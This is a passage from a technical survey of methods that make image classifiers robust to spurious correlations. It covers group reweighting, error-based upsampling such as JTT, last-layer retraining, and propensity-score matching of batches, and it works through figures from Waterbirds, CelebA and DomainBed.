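Most of the accuracy comes from the balanced stage, and the added data contribute three to four points. PDE's lead over Group DRO on Waterbirds depends on the baseline, since Sagawa and colleagues reported 91.4% for Group DRO after tuning. But PDE is much faster, reaching its best result on Waterbirds after the equivalent of 8.9 passes over the full training set, compared with 92 for Group DRO. At PDE's higher learning rate, Group DRO reached only 77.3%. Deng and colleagues think fast training on balanced batches fits the small groups before the network has seen most of the large ones, which then dominate the later gradients.

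The best Waterbirds runs added 10 images at a time; adding 50 lowered worst-group accuracy to 88.1%. If the model trains for at least one pass over the current subset after each addition of 10, 8.9 full passes allow only about 730 additional images, so the selected model has probably seen no more than a fifth of the training set. In practice, PDE is closer to subsampling with some extra data than to a method that uses all the data.

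Deng and colleagues argue that the model keeps the real feature after the balanced stage because of momentum, the running average of past gradients that many optimisers use. The evidence is mixed. When momentum was reset after the balanced stage, performance declined rapidly on Waterbirds, but on their synthetic data the score fell only half a point, from 93.0% to 92.5%. Adding all the remaining synthetic data at once lowered the score by 19 points, so the slow expansion seems to matter more. It also adds settings to tune, including the length of the balanced stage and the size of each addition.

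### Wrong labels and irreducible loss

A group can have a high loss because it needs more training or because its labels are wrong. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) tests this with two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, after flipping 20% of the labels in one of the large groups. The model couldn't memorise the flipped labels, so that group always had the highest loss. Group DRO ended up training on it alone, giving no weight to the clean minority group.

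This follows from the update rule. If 20% of a group's labels are flipped at random, even the best possible predictions have an average logistic loss of about 0.5 on that group. If the clean groups have a loss of 0.1 and ηq is 0.5, the noisy group's weight grows by 22% relative to theirs at every update, or by a factor of 22,000 over 50 updates. Strong regularisation can make this worse because it stops the network from memorising the wrong labels, which keeps their loss high.

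The paper's alternative, CGD, sets the weights according to how the groups affect one another in training. It avoided concentrating on the noisy group, and the variance of the learned parameters over six runs fell from 1.88 to 0.32. Another approach weights groups by regret, the difference between a group's loss and the lowest loss achievable on that group. A noisy group at its lowest achievable loss has no regret and gets no weight, but that minimum is hard to estimate for a group of 56 images. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies minimax regret to language models.

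The problem is hard to fix because methods for noisy labels usually treat low-loss examples as correctly labelled, while methods for group robustness prioritise high-loss ones, as *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) points out. Methods that upweight individual errors without group labels are also at risk. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) found that one of them, JTT, mainly upweighted mislabelled images.

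### Small groups and imperfect group labels

Small groups also make the loss estimates noisy. If a random batch contains only one waterbird on land and its loss is 3, an update with ηq = 0.5 multiplies the group's weight by 4.5. A smaller ηq averages this noise over more batches, but the weights then respond more slowly to real changes in the loss.

All three methods need a group label for every training example, but the labels don't have to be perfect. Sagawa and colleagues trained Group DRO on CelebA using "wearing lipstick" in place of gender, plus four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

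Recent work extends adaptive weighting to language models, where the right grouping is often less obvious. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies Group DRO to reinforcement learning. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reweights groups while fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to annotate text, and several ways of grouping the annotations gave similar results. However, when the weights applied to whole examples, easy and hard annotations in the same example got the same weight. These groups come from the annotation scheme, so the results provide little evidence about spurious attributes.

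### When the proportions settle

Schrouff and colleagues expect adaptive resampling to share some failures of fixed balancing. If the sampler settles on fixed proportions, the rest of training is the same as training on a fixed, reweighted dataset, so a second misleading feature that the groups leave out can still predict the label. They expect the same trouble with "entangled" data, in which some feature of the input depends on both the label and the spurious attribute.

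They also suggest that varying the proportions early in training might help a network learn separate representations of the label and the attribute, which could last after the proportions settle. They tested neither idea. One test would be to record the proportions an adaptive sampler settles on, train a second model with those proportions from the start, and compare the two models on data with a known second confounder.

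## Balancing when the spurious attribute is not labelled

Group DRO, FairBatch and progressive data expansion rely on labels for the spurious attribute, but often nobody has recorded them, and sometimes nobody knows what the attribute is. The methods in this section find a measurable substitute that tends to mark minority examples, such as a model's errors, and balance on that instead. Many of them still need group labels for validation.

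In Waterbirds, the odds that a bird is a waterbird are 359 times as high on water backgrounds as on land. A simple way to check substitute background labels is to measure how far balancing with them lowers this factor. Balancing with the true labels lowers it to 1, and imperfect labels leave it between 1 and 359.

### Repeating a model's early errors

Just Train Twice (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a network with limited capacity or training time learns the spurious attribute first, so its errors should be mostly minority examples.

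1. Train a model in the ordinary way for T epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, which form the error set.
3. Train a second model on data that contain each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.

On Waterbirds, tuning gave T = 60 and λ = 100. Very strong weight decay kept the first network from memorising the exceptions even over 60 epochs. Worst-group accuracy was high for T between 40 and 60 and lower outside that range. A network trained for too long may fit every training example, which leaves the error set empty.

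Across the four standard benchmarks, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points on average over ordinary training, which closed about 75% of the gap to Group DRO. (The gain almost disappeared when Idrissi and colleagues tuned ordinary training more thoroughly.)

Liu and colleagues also used the true group labels to examine which groups the error sets contained. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, and these made up 19.1% of the set, which implies about 257 errors in total. Their figures for the other groups give the following approximate counts.

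| Group | In the error set | Share of the training set | Share after 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 4 of 3,498 | 73% | 13% |
| Landbirds on water | 69 of 184 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on land | 49 of 56 | 1% | 16% |
| Waterbirds on water | 136 of 1,057 | 22% | 48% |

JTT reduces the factor from 359 to about 1.6, so on this dataset it nearly removes the correlation without using any background labels.

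More than half of the errors are waterbirds on water, whose background matches their label. Even so, removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Liu and colleagues attribute their presence and usefulness to the rarity of the waterbird label. The table suggests that they also help by keeping the correlation from reversing. Without them, the second training set would have about 7,000 landbirds on water and only 1,057 waterbirds there, so the odds of a waterbird would be eight times as high on land as on water.

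The result is different on CelebA, where the same arithmetic gives an error set of about 14,000 portraits, three quarters of them blond women. With 50 copies of each, the share of blond people in the data rises from 15% to 72%. But the odds of being blond are still about 17 times as high for women as for men, compared with 15 times in the original data. JTT reached 81.1% without weakening the correlation. It seems to have worked as a heavy form of class balancing, and Idrissi and colleagues got a similar score, 82.9%, from plain class oversampling.

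On CivilComments, the error set is almost the same as the toxic class. Toxic comments appear in it about 8.5 times as often as in the data, whichever identity they mention. Including six copies of each error reduces the ratio of non-toxic to toxic comments from 7.85:1 to about 1.3:1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that simple label balancing does about as well as Group DRO on this dataset.

The assumption fails most clearly on MultiNLI. The worst group consists of sentence pairs with a negation word where the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. The error set contains 67% of these pairs but also about 30% of the whole training set, so only 2.2% of the errors belong to the worst group. JTT gained 4.7 points on MultiNLI, its smallest gain on the four datasets.

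Keeping the error set fixed also matters. When Liu and colleagues recomputed it from the second model every 50 epochs, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6%. Recomputing it every 20 epochs gave 72.1%, no better than ordinary training. They saw a similar problem with CVaR DRO, which continually trains on the fraction of examples with the highest current loss. The share of waterbirds on land in that fraction swung between 1% and 10%, because these examples left the fraction once the model learned them and returned when it forgot them.

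### Learning from Failure

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train the two models side by side and give each example a continuous weight. They first tested when a spurious attribute does harm, and found that it did so only when it was easier to learn than the target attribute. In their version of coloured MNIST, each of the ten digits mostly appears in its own colour. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on test data without the correlation, compared with 96.4% for one trained on uncorrelated data. When the task was to name the colour, with the digit as the spurious attribute, the correlation barely reduced accuracy.

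In the harmful case, the loss on examples that fit the correlation quickly fell to near zero, while the loss on the others rose at first and came down later. The method exploits this difference. For each batch:

1. Update a biased model with the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the ordinary loss of both models on each example.
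3. Weight each example by W = biased loss / (biased loss + debiased loss), and update the debiased model on the weighted loss.

The loss in the first step multiplies the ordinary gradient by p^q. With q = 0.5, an example the model already gets right with p = 0.9 keeps 95% of its gradient, while one with p = 0.1 keeps 32%. The biased model's training therefore concentrates on examples that were easy for it from the start.

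If a waterbird on land has a loss of 2.0 under the biased model and 0.5 under the debiased one, its weight is 0.8. A waterbird on water with losses of 0.05 and 0.5 has a weight of 0.09.

Nam and colleagues' method, Learning from Failure, made its largest gains on artificial data. On coloured MNIST with 99.5% of the training images fitting the correlation, it raised accuracy on uncorrelated test data from 35.3% to 63.4%, while Group DRO, which had the colour labels, reached 59.7%. Its gains were smaller on the standard benchmarks. In Liu and colleagues' runs, it reached 78.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training, and gained only 1.4 points on CivilComments.

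### When the early model is the less biased one

Both methods assume that a model relies most on the spurious attribute early in training. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports the opposite on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy fell during training. If the early model is less biased, its errors don't reliably identify examples from the minority groups.

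LaBonte and colleagues later traced this decline, which also occurred on CelebA, to the class oversampling used in those runs. This is the collapse under class balancing described earlier. They conclude that methods such as JTT may be justified only with appropriate class balancing. The decline therefore counts less against JTT itself, whose first model trains on the data without resampling. But adding class oversampling to the first stage, which looks like a harmless improvement, could make the error set much less useful.

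An alternative is to compare a model from early in training with the fully trained one and select the examples on which they disagree most. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* notes that this works regardless of which model depends more on the spurious feature, as long as the difference in their dependence is large.

### Sampling both ends of the loss

JTT looks only at examples the model finds hard, and it needs the right number of copies to balance them against the rest. EVaLS, from Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, takes equal numbers of hard and easy examples instead:

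1. Train a network in the ordinary way, then freeze everything except its last layer.
2. Split the validation set at random into two halves.
3. In the first half, select the k examples with the highest loss and the k with the lowest loss from each class.
4. Retrain the last layer on these examples.
5. Repeat for several values of k, and use the second half to choose between them.

If the highest losses all belong to the minority group and the lowest all to the majority, each class ends up split evenly between the two groups. The last step, choosing k, would normally need group labels. EVaLS instead uses an existing technique, EIIL, which uses the first model's predictions to split the data into two sets with different mixes of groups. Splitting each set again by class label gives four sets for a two-class problem, and EVaLS keeps the k that gives the best accuracy on the worst of them.

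Ghaznavi and colleagues work out when such a selection can be balanced at all. They assume that within a class the network's output score (the logit) follows one normal distribution for the minority group, with mean μmin and standard deviation σmin, and another for the majority group, with μmaj and σmaj. Let ε be the minority's share of the class. If the minority's scores vary more than the majority's, some pair of cut-offs always gives a balanced selection. If they vary less, several conditions have to hold, including

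ε ≥ sigmoid( −(μmaj − μmin)² / (2(σmaj² − σmin²)) − ln(σmaj/σmin) )

where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Rearranged, this says that there must be some score at which minority examples are at least as common as majority ones. In the Waterbirds training set, 5% of the waterbirds are on land. If σmaj were 2 and σmin were 1, the two means would have to be at least 3.7 apart. For a minority of 1%, the distance would be 4.8. A rarer minority therefore has to stand out more clearly.

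The result guarantees only that suitable cut-offs exist, and they may select different numbers of examples from the high-loss and low-loss ends. For simplicity, EVaLS takes k examples from each end. If only 60% of the selected high-loss examples belong to the minority group and all the selected low-loss examples belong to the majority, the minority makes up 30% of the selection.

Without any group labels, EVaLS reached 88.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 85.3% on CelebA, compared with 66.4% and 47.4% for ordinary training. CelebA is the better test, because the Waterbirds validation set is balanced by background, so even a random selection from it would be balanced. On CelebA, EVaLS has to select the blond men, and the half of the validation set used for retraining contains only about 91 of them.

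EVaLS also depended less on a single known attribute. Ghaznavi and colleagues built images with two spurious attributes, style and colour, and gave a group-balancing method labels for style only. EVaLS had no labels for either attribute, but it did better on the worst group defined by both, and its lead grew as the colour correlation became stronger.

The method fails when the groups can't be inferred from the model's outputs. On datasets with a strong spurious correlation, the minority group's share differed between EIIL's two sets by an average of 28.7 percentage points. But the difference was 0.8 points in the toxic class of CivilComments and below 2 points in two of the MultiNLI classes. Ghaznavi and colleagues treat both datasets as out of scope for the version without labels. The method is also weaker on small datasets, because few examples remain for retraining.

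### Clusters of prediction behaviour

A loss is a single number, so it can't separate an image with a misleading background from one with a blurry bird. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, use descriptions of the images to find out what the classifier relies on:

1. Caption every training image with a pretrained vision-language model, and keep the nouns and adjectives as possible attributes.
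2. For each class and attribute, compare the classifier's accuracy on images with the attribute and on images without it.
3. Represent each image by the scores of the attributes in its caption, and group the images into K clusters.
4. Train the network to predict the cluster as well as the class, drawing equally from the clusters within each class.
5. Repeat, since removing one dependence may strengthen another.

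The score in the second step is tanh |ln(accuracy with the attribute / accuracy without it)|, which runs from 0 to 1. If a classifier recognises 96% of waterbirds with "water" in the caption and 73% of those without it, the score is 0.27. An attribute scores zero if every member of the class has it or none does.

This method produces attributes that a person can read, and Zheng and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on five datasets. However, the accuracies are measured on the training set. A network that has memorised all its training images has 100% accuracy with and without every attribute, so every score is zero and there is nothing to cluster. The first classifier therefore has to make some mistakes on the training images, as in JTT. The score also measures how much the classifier relies on an attribute, but not whether that reliance is legitimate. For example, captions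 might mention webbed feet for only some waterbird images, and balancing would then weaken a valid clue.

Li, Liu and colleagues use distances between the network's internal features instead of captions. They compute the average feature vector, or centroid, of each class, and treat an image as a minority example if its features are closer to another class's centroid than to that of its own class. For example, the features of a waterbird in a forest would be closer to the landbird centroid.

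They prove that this separates the groups perfectly in a simple model with two classes. If ρ is the share of examples that fit the correlation and B is the strength of the spurious feature relative to the real one, their condition comes down to

(2ρ − 1)B² > 1

The spurious feature has to be at least 5% stronger than the real one at ρ = 0.95, and at least 41% stronger at ρ = 0.75. In balanced data the condition never holds. So the method finds the groups only if the correlation is strong enough to do serious damage. Li, Liu and colleagues accept that it may not suit weaker biases.

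They use the inferred groups twice, first to learn a transformation that shrinks the spurious features, then to draw equally from presumed minority and majority examples when they retrain the classifier. On Waterbirds, balanced sampling alone raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.9%, the transformation alone raised it to 87.9%, and the two together reached 91.4%. Sampling alone therefore provides most of the benefit, although the balanced validation set makes it look better than it might elsewhere.

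### Weights without groups

Class-conditional distribution balancing, from Zhao, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Group Robust Classification*, doesn't sort examples into groups at all. It looks for weights that make the label as uncertain as possible to someone who knows only the spurious features Z. The measure of that uncertainty is the conditional entropy

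H(Y|Z) = H(Y) − I(Y;Z)

where H(Y) is highest when all classes are equally common and the mutual information I(Y;Z) is zero when Y and Z are independent. Maximising H(Y|Z) therefore balances the classes and breaks the correlation at the same time. The procedure has three stages:

1. Train a deliberately biased network on a random part of the training set, with a penalty that pulls examples of the same class together.
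2. Compute its features for all training examples. Within each class, find weights that sum to 1 and bring the mean and covariance of the features as close as possible to those of the whole dataset.
3. Train a new classifier in the ordinary way, drawing examples according to their weights.

If the features captured only the background, 74% of the waterbirds and 74% of the landbirds would have land backgrounds, the same share as in the whole training set. The two classes would be equally common and independent of the background, but land scenes would still be more common than water scenes, unlike with group balancing.

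Zhao and colleagues clip the logarithms of the weights to between −T and T before rescaling, so no example in a class can count more than e^(2T) times as much as another. The best T on Waterbirds was about 1.5, which limits this ratio to 20. More heavily biased data needed a T of about 2.5, which limits it to 148. The minority groups in Waterbirds ended up with roughly ten times the weight of the majority groups. If that holds within both classes, the factor of 359 falls to about 3.6.

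Worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs, was 90.5% on Waterbirds, 85.3% on CelebA and 75.0% on CivilComments. On coloured MNIST, where only 0.5% of images went against the correlation, accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 35.2% for ordinary training and 63.1% for Group DRO with colour labels.

This method depends on the first network's features being mostly spurious. If they also describe the bird, the second stage will favour the least typical examples of each class, such as waterbirds that look like landbirds. This is why the size of the first training set matters so much. Training on 30% to 50% of the data worked best, while training on all of it taught the network too much about the real features. With only 10% of Waterbirds, the background became less dominant again, probably because there were so few images.

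### Blurring the images

Most of these signals come from a model that hasn't finished learning. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, a short note from August, Kumar (2026) proposes one for a fully trained network. Such a network should classify majority images by a shared rule and memorise the exceptions one by one, and its memorised predictions should change more easily when the image is perturbed. The method blurs every training image, flags those whose predicted class changes, and splits each class into flagged and unflagged images. A second network then trains with equal shares of the resulting four sets.

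On Waterbirds, blurring flagged 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% and 3.5% of the two majority groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels.

This result comes from one run on one dataset with one strength of blur, so we can't tell how much it would vary. The explanation is also uncertain. Blur destroys the details of a bird but leaves the colours of a forest or lake mostly intact, so the predictions might flip because the network falls back on the background, whether or not it memorised anything. If so, the method would fail on a spurious attribute made of fine detail, such as a small tag on an X-ray.

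### False alarms and missed examples

Blurring flagged 462 images, of which only 169 belonged to a minority group. The makeup of a batch of 128 suggests that flagging the other images does more harm than Kumar claims. Kumar argues that the harm is small because giving a majority image extra weight does much less harm than giving a minority image too little.

| | As flagged | Without the false alarms | Without the misses | True groups |
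|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 52.7 | 31.5 | 50.6 | 32 |
| Landbirds on water | 11.3 | 32.5 | 13.4 | 32 |
| Waterbirds on land | 16.9 | 32.5 | 19.3 | 32 |
| Waterbirds on water | 47.1 | 31.5 | 44.7 | 32 |
| Odds of a waterbird, water relative to land | 13 | 0.9 | 8.8 | 1 |

Removing every false alarm would break the correlation almost completely, even with 30% of the minority images still missing, whereas finding all the missing images would barely help. Each flagged set gets a fixed quarter of the batch, so every false alarm takes up room that a minority image would otherwise have. Two thirds of the flagged landbirds are false alarms, since they are on land.

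Kumar's test results fit this account. Accuracy on landbirds on water, the group that the false alarms displace most, rose by only 3.2 points, compared with 11.9 points with true labels. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose by 23.5 points out of a possible 28.5.

The claim makes more sense for a method like JTT, which gives every flagged example a fixed number of copies, so a false alarm doesn't take copies away from a minority image. Some false alarms are also useful, as with the waterbirds on water.

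### Wrong labels

A false alarm does more harm when its label is wrong, because it trains the model on the error instead of just wasting space in the batch. Every signal in this section is likely to pick out mislabelled examples. If a network recognises birds, its correct prediction for a mislabelled bird will count as an error and produce a high loss, and the network will memorise the wrong label late in training. Nam and colleagues compare how networks learn minority examples to how they learn random labels.

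LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains incorrect labels. Suppose ten landbirds in the training set are labelled "waterbird" and blurring flags all ten. These ten would join the 76 flagged waterbirds and make up about 3% of every batch, compared with 0.2% in ordinary training. JTT would show each of them 100 times per epoch, which is consistent with the finding in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* that JTT mainly upweighted mislabelled images.

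Learning from Failure protects only weakly against wrong labels. If both models have a loss of 2.0 on a mislabelled image, its weight is 0.5, lower than the 0.8 of the waterbird on land in the earlier example. But its weighted loss is 1.0, while the waterbird's is 0.4, so the mislabelled image still has more influence. EVaLS is most vulnerable to wrong labels when k is small, because the very highest losses are the most likely to come from them.

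Before sampling, the method of Li, Liu and colleagues drops any presumed minority example that still lies closer to another class after the transformation has shrunk the spurious features. This should help filter out mislabelled examples, because a waterbird in a forest should move back towards the other waterbirds, while a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird should not.

### Repeating or discarding difficult examples

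Results from data pruning, which discards part of the training set, seem to conflict with these methods. JTT repeats examples that are difficult for a model, but in the Waterbirds experiments of *Mind the Tail*, training on small subsets of easy examples worked much better than training on subsets of difficult ones.

Those subsets had the same group proportions, which resolves most of the conflict. An image can be difficult because its background is misleading, and repeating such images changes the group proportions. It can also be difficult because the bird is hidden, blurred or mislabelled, and repeating those images only causes problems. Liu and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds by replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%, so JTT benefits from the groups its errors belong to and hardly at all from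 their difficulty.

It would therefore make sense to find the groups first and then remove the most difficult examples within each one. The reverse order could remove most of a minority group. JTT's error set on Waterbirds contains 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, so discarding that set as too difficult would leave seven.

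## Matching examples within a batch

A sampler can also balance a batch while filling it, by choosing images in pairs. For example, it can pair each image of a landbird in a forest with one of a waterbird in a forest and add both. The two images share a background, so the background can't explain why their labels differ.

### Matching in medicine

Statisticians use matching to estimate the effect of a treatment. Suppose doctors give a blood-pressure drug mostly to older patients. Comparing everyone who took the drug with everyone who didn't would confuse the drug's effect with the effect of age. A statistician can instead compare each treated patient with an untreated patient of the same age. A randomised trial doesn't need this step, because random assignment makes the two groups similar in age.

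*Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (Wang, Saxon and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to classification. The label corresponds to the treatment, the spurious attribute to the patient's age, and the image to the outcome.

Since Waterbirds has background labels, we can work out how matching changes a batch of 128 images. Half are drawn at random and the rest are their partners. The table also includes the opposite kind of pair, with the same bird type on different backgrounds, which some methods use.

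| | Same background, other bird | Same bird, other background | Group-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 47.4 | 49.1 | 32 |
| Landbirds on water | 16.6 | 49.1 | 32 |
| Waterbirds on land | 47.4 | 14.9 | 32 |
| Waterbirds on water | 16.6 | 14.9 | 32 |

All three schemes make bird and background independent. Matching on the background makes the two labels equally common and keeps the frequency of each background. Pairs that share a label instead make the backgrounds equally common and keep the frequency of each label.

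Matching on the background relies heavily on the rarest group, waterbirds on land, because most random draws are landbirds on land and each of them needs a waterbird on land as its partner. Each of the 56 waterbirds on land appears about 32 times in 4,795 draws, compared with 21 times under group balancing and 10 times with the other kind of pair. This repetition raises the risk that the model memorises those 56 examples.

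### Inferring what to match on

Wang and colleagues assume that nobody has labelled the spurious attribute, but that the training data come from several environments, such as different hospitals or camera sites. In their causal graph, the label Y and a hidden attribute Z together produce the image X:

X = f(Y, Z) + ε

The function f is the same in every environment and ε is random noise. Only the frequencies of Y and the link between Y and Z may change. Different combinations of Y and Z must produce different images before noise, and Z must not determine Y. (Balancing can fail under other causal graphs.)

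They train a variational autoencoder (VAE) to infer Z. Its encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder tries to reconstruct the image from that list. Both networks also receive the label, so the list only needs to describe everything else, such as colour. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises lists that are unlikely under pᵉ(Z|Y), a distribution the VAE learns for each label in each environment e.

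As a check, Wang and colleagues gave the decoder Z from a coloured digit together with a different label. The decoder drew the new digit in the old colour and kept some of the old style.

Matching on every number in Z would make good partners hard to find. Wang and colleagues therefore match on the propensity score, which is the probability of each label given Z. Bayes' rule gives it from quantities they already have:

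pᵉ(y|Z) = pᵉ(Z|y) pᵉ(y) / Σ pᵉ(Z|i) pᵉ(i), summed over all labels i

If Z captured only the background on Waterbirds, the score for "waterbird" would be 0.85 in any water scene and 0.02 in any land scene. An ocean scene could then match a lake scene, although they look different. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved in 1983 that matching on such a score is enough to make a two-valued treatment independent of Z, and Wang and colleagues extend the proof to any number of labels.

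### Building the batch

With m labels and a matches per example, the sampler works as follows:

1. Draw the same number of examples at random from each training environment.
2. For each example, pick a of the other m − 1 labels at random, without repeats.
3. For each of these labels, search the same environment for the example with the closest propensity score, and add it to the batch.

If every match is exact and a = m − 1, all labels are equally likely for every value of Z. With fewer matches, some of the correlation remains. Let p be the probability of a label given Z in the original data. An example with that label can enter the batch as a random draw, with probability p, or as a partner for an example with another label, with probability (1 − p) · a/(m − 1). Each draw adds a + 1 examples, so the label's new share is

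[p + (1 − p) · a/(m − 1)] / (a + 1)

Suppose there are ten labels and a colour goes with one of them 90% of the time.

| Matches per example | Probability of the usual label, given the colour | Probability of each other label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The first match provides most of the benefit. Adding more brings the batch closer to balance but also introduces more poorly matched examples, because the inferred Z is imperfect. On a ten-class dataset of coloured digits, accuracy rose with the number of matches, then levelled off and declined slightly. Wang and colleagues used four matches on that dataset.

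With many classes, a few matches leave the data far from balanced. The experiments on DomainNet, which has 345 classes, used five matches. If 90% of the examples with some attribute belonged to one class, five matches would reduce that share to 15%, but the class would still be about 60 times as likely as any other.

### When balanced training is the safest choice

Wang and colleagues prove that the best possible classifier for balanced data is minimax optimal, meaning that its loss in its worst environment is as low as possible. Besides the causal graph, the theorem has two conditions:

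- In balanced data, Y and Z are independent once the image is known. Roughly, the image must allow the label and the attribute to be read off separately.
- For every environment where Y and Z are correlated, there is another environment where the best classifier for the first does worse than random guessing.

The proof starts with balanced data, in which Z has no information about Y. The predictions of a classifier trained on this data therefore depend only on the stable link between image and label, and they are at least as good as guessing in every environment. By the second condition, a classifier trained on correlated data is worse than guessing in at least one environment, so its worst case is worse.

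The second condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because the theorem uses cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a Waterbirds classifier uses only the background and is always 95% confident. It does worse than guessing when the background agrees with the label in fewer than 78% of images. But if the correlation never weakens that much in use, the theorem doesn't apply to this classifier, and using the background may be the better choice.

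The theorem's definition of "balanced" also requires all labels to be equally common. The proof compares this case with environments where Y and Z are correlated, but it leaves out environments where Y and Z are independent and some labels are more common than others. It therefore doesn't show whether group balancing or joint balancing is better.

### How many environments the VAE needs

The second theorem concerns whether the VAE can recover the true Z at all. It assumes that the VAE fits the data perfectly and that, given the label and environment, the numbers in Z are independent and follow distributions from a standard family. The main requirement is

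m × (number of training environments) > n × k

where n is how many numbers Z contains and k is how many parameters describe the distribution of each. For a normal distribution, k is 2, or 1 if the variance is fixed.

The combinations of label and environment also have to differ enough. Ten hospitals where the attribute relates to the label in the same way are no more useful than one. If the conditions hold, the theorem shows that Z can be recovered up to a change of coordinates, which doesn't affect the propensity score.

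Waterbirds has two labels and a single environment, so the left side is 2 and Z could contain only one number, with a fixed variance. There is little reason to expect that number to represent the background rather than, say, the brightness of the photograph.

### Results on ColoredMNIST

In this version of ColoredMNIST, the task is to tell whether a digit, coloured red or green, is below 5. As before, deliberate label noise limits a classifier that ignores colour to 75% accuracy. Wang and colleagues also use a version with ten classes and ten colours.

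Their description of the ten-class data seems to have the colour probability the wrong way round. They write that each digit gets its usual colour with probability *e*, where *e* is 0.1 and 0.2 in the training environments and 0.9 in the test environment. On that reading, the first training environment would have no correlation, since one digit in ten would get its usual colour by chance. Ordinary training would then gain little from using colour, and would be very unlikely to score as low as 14% on the test. So *e* must be the probability that a digit gets a different colour. This fits the decline in accuracy as *e* rises in the test data, and the paper's appendix, which labels the two-class environments +90%, +80% and −90%.

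The results are for the hardest case, where the training environments have the strong colour correlation and the test environment does not. CORAL is an existing method that makes the mean and covariance of a network's features similar across environments.

| Test accuracy | Ordinary, random batches | Ordinary, matched batches | CORAL, random batches | CORAL, matched batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
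| Ten classes | 14.3 | 69.8 | 13.1 | 70.1 |
| Two classes | 10.0 | 37.6 | 9.9 | 57.2 |

Matching nearly solves the ten-class problem. The two-class result is odd, because one match per example should be enough for complete balance, yet ordinary training with matched batches is still less accurate than random guessing. Choosing the model with test data raised accuracy only from 37.6% to 38.4%.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, show that matching can work on the two-class version. They replace the VAE with a network that extracts features from each image and uses them, together with the label, to predict which environment the image came from. Colour helps with this prediction when the label is known, because its link to the label differs between environments. But with training correlations of 90% and 80% and environments of equal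 size, colour and label together are a weak signal, identifying the right environment only 55% of the time.

They then match each example with its nearest neighbour that has a different label and balance the validation set in the same way. Accuracy in the reversed environment rose from 10.0% to 30.7% when they balanced only the validation set, and to 69.7% when they also balanced the training batches. On a version of CelebA where hats correlate with the absence of a beard, the same steps raised accuracy from 16.8% to 37.4% and then to 61.0%.

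Wang and colleagues advised against relying on a matched validation set because validation sets are often too small to provide good matches. These results suggest that using one can still be well worthwhile.

### Results on DomainBed

ColoredMNIST is one of seven datasets in DomainBed, a benchmark in which models are trained on some environments and tested on another. Wang and colleagues report the following accuracies, averaged over the choice of test environment. The last row is calculated from the others.

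| | Classes | Ordinary | Ordinary, matched | CORAL | CORAL, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 2 | 51.5 | 60.1 | 51.5 | 66.6 |
| RotatedMNIST | 10 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| VLCS | 5 | 77.5 | 76.1 | 78.8 | 76.4 |
| PACS | 7 | 85.5 | 86.1 | 86.2 | 86.7 |
| OfficeHome | 65 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 68.7 | 69.6 |
| TerraIncognita | 10 | 46.1 | 48.0 | 47.6 | 47.0 |
| DomainNet | 345 | 40.9 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 43.9 |
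| Average | | 66.6 | 68.2 | 67.5 | 69.7 |
| Average without ColoredMNIST | | 69.1 | 69.6 | 70.1 | 70.2 |

The average gains are 1.6 points for ordinary training and 2.2 points for CORAL, but most of the improvement comes from ColoredMNIST. Without that dataset, the average gains shrink to about 0.5 and 0.1 points. Gains this small could be due to chance, since each result comes from three runs and the standard deviation is a point or more on some datasets.

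The results partly fit the theory. DomainNet and OfficeHome have many classes, which allows a longer Z, and both improve. VLCS has five classes and three training environments, which limits Z to seven numbers for describing varied photographs, and performance on it gets worse. The sampler has nothing to fix in RotatedMNIST, because it matches only within environments and all the digits within an environment have the same rotation.

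Many of these datasets don't test for spurious correlations. In PACS, for instance, models train on some styles, such as photographs and cartoons, and are tested on another, such as sketches. Li, Wu and colleagues also found that their method slightly lowered accuracy on PACS and OfficeHome. Matching seems to help a lot when an attribute's link to the label changes between environments, but very little when the images themselves look different.

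### Mixing the pairs

A training method can also combine the two images in a pair. Mixup is a common technique that blends two random images, and their labels, in the same proportion. LISA, from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, chooses the pairs deliberately:

1. Draw a batch and a mixing ratio λ between 0 and 1.
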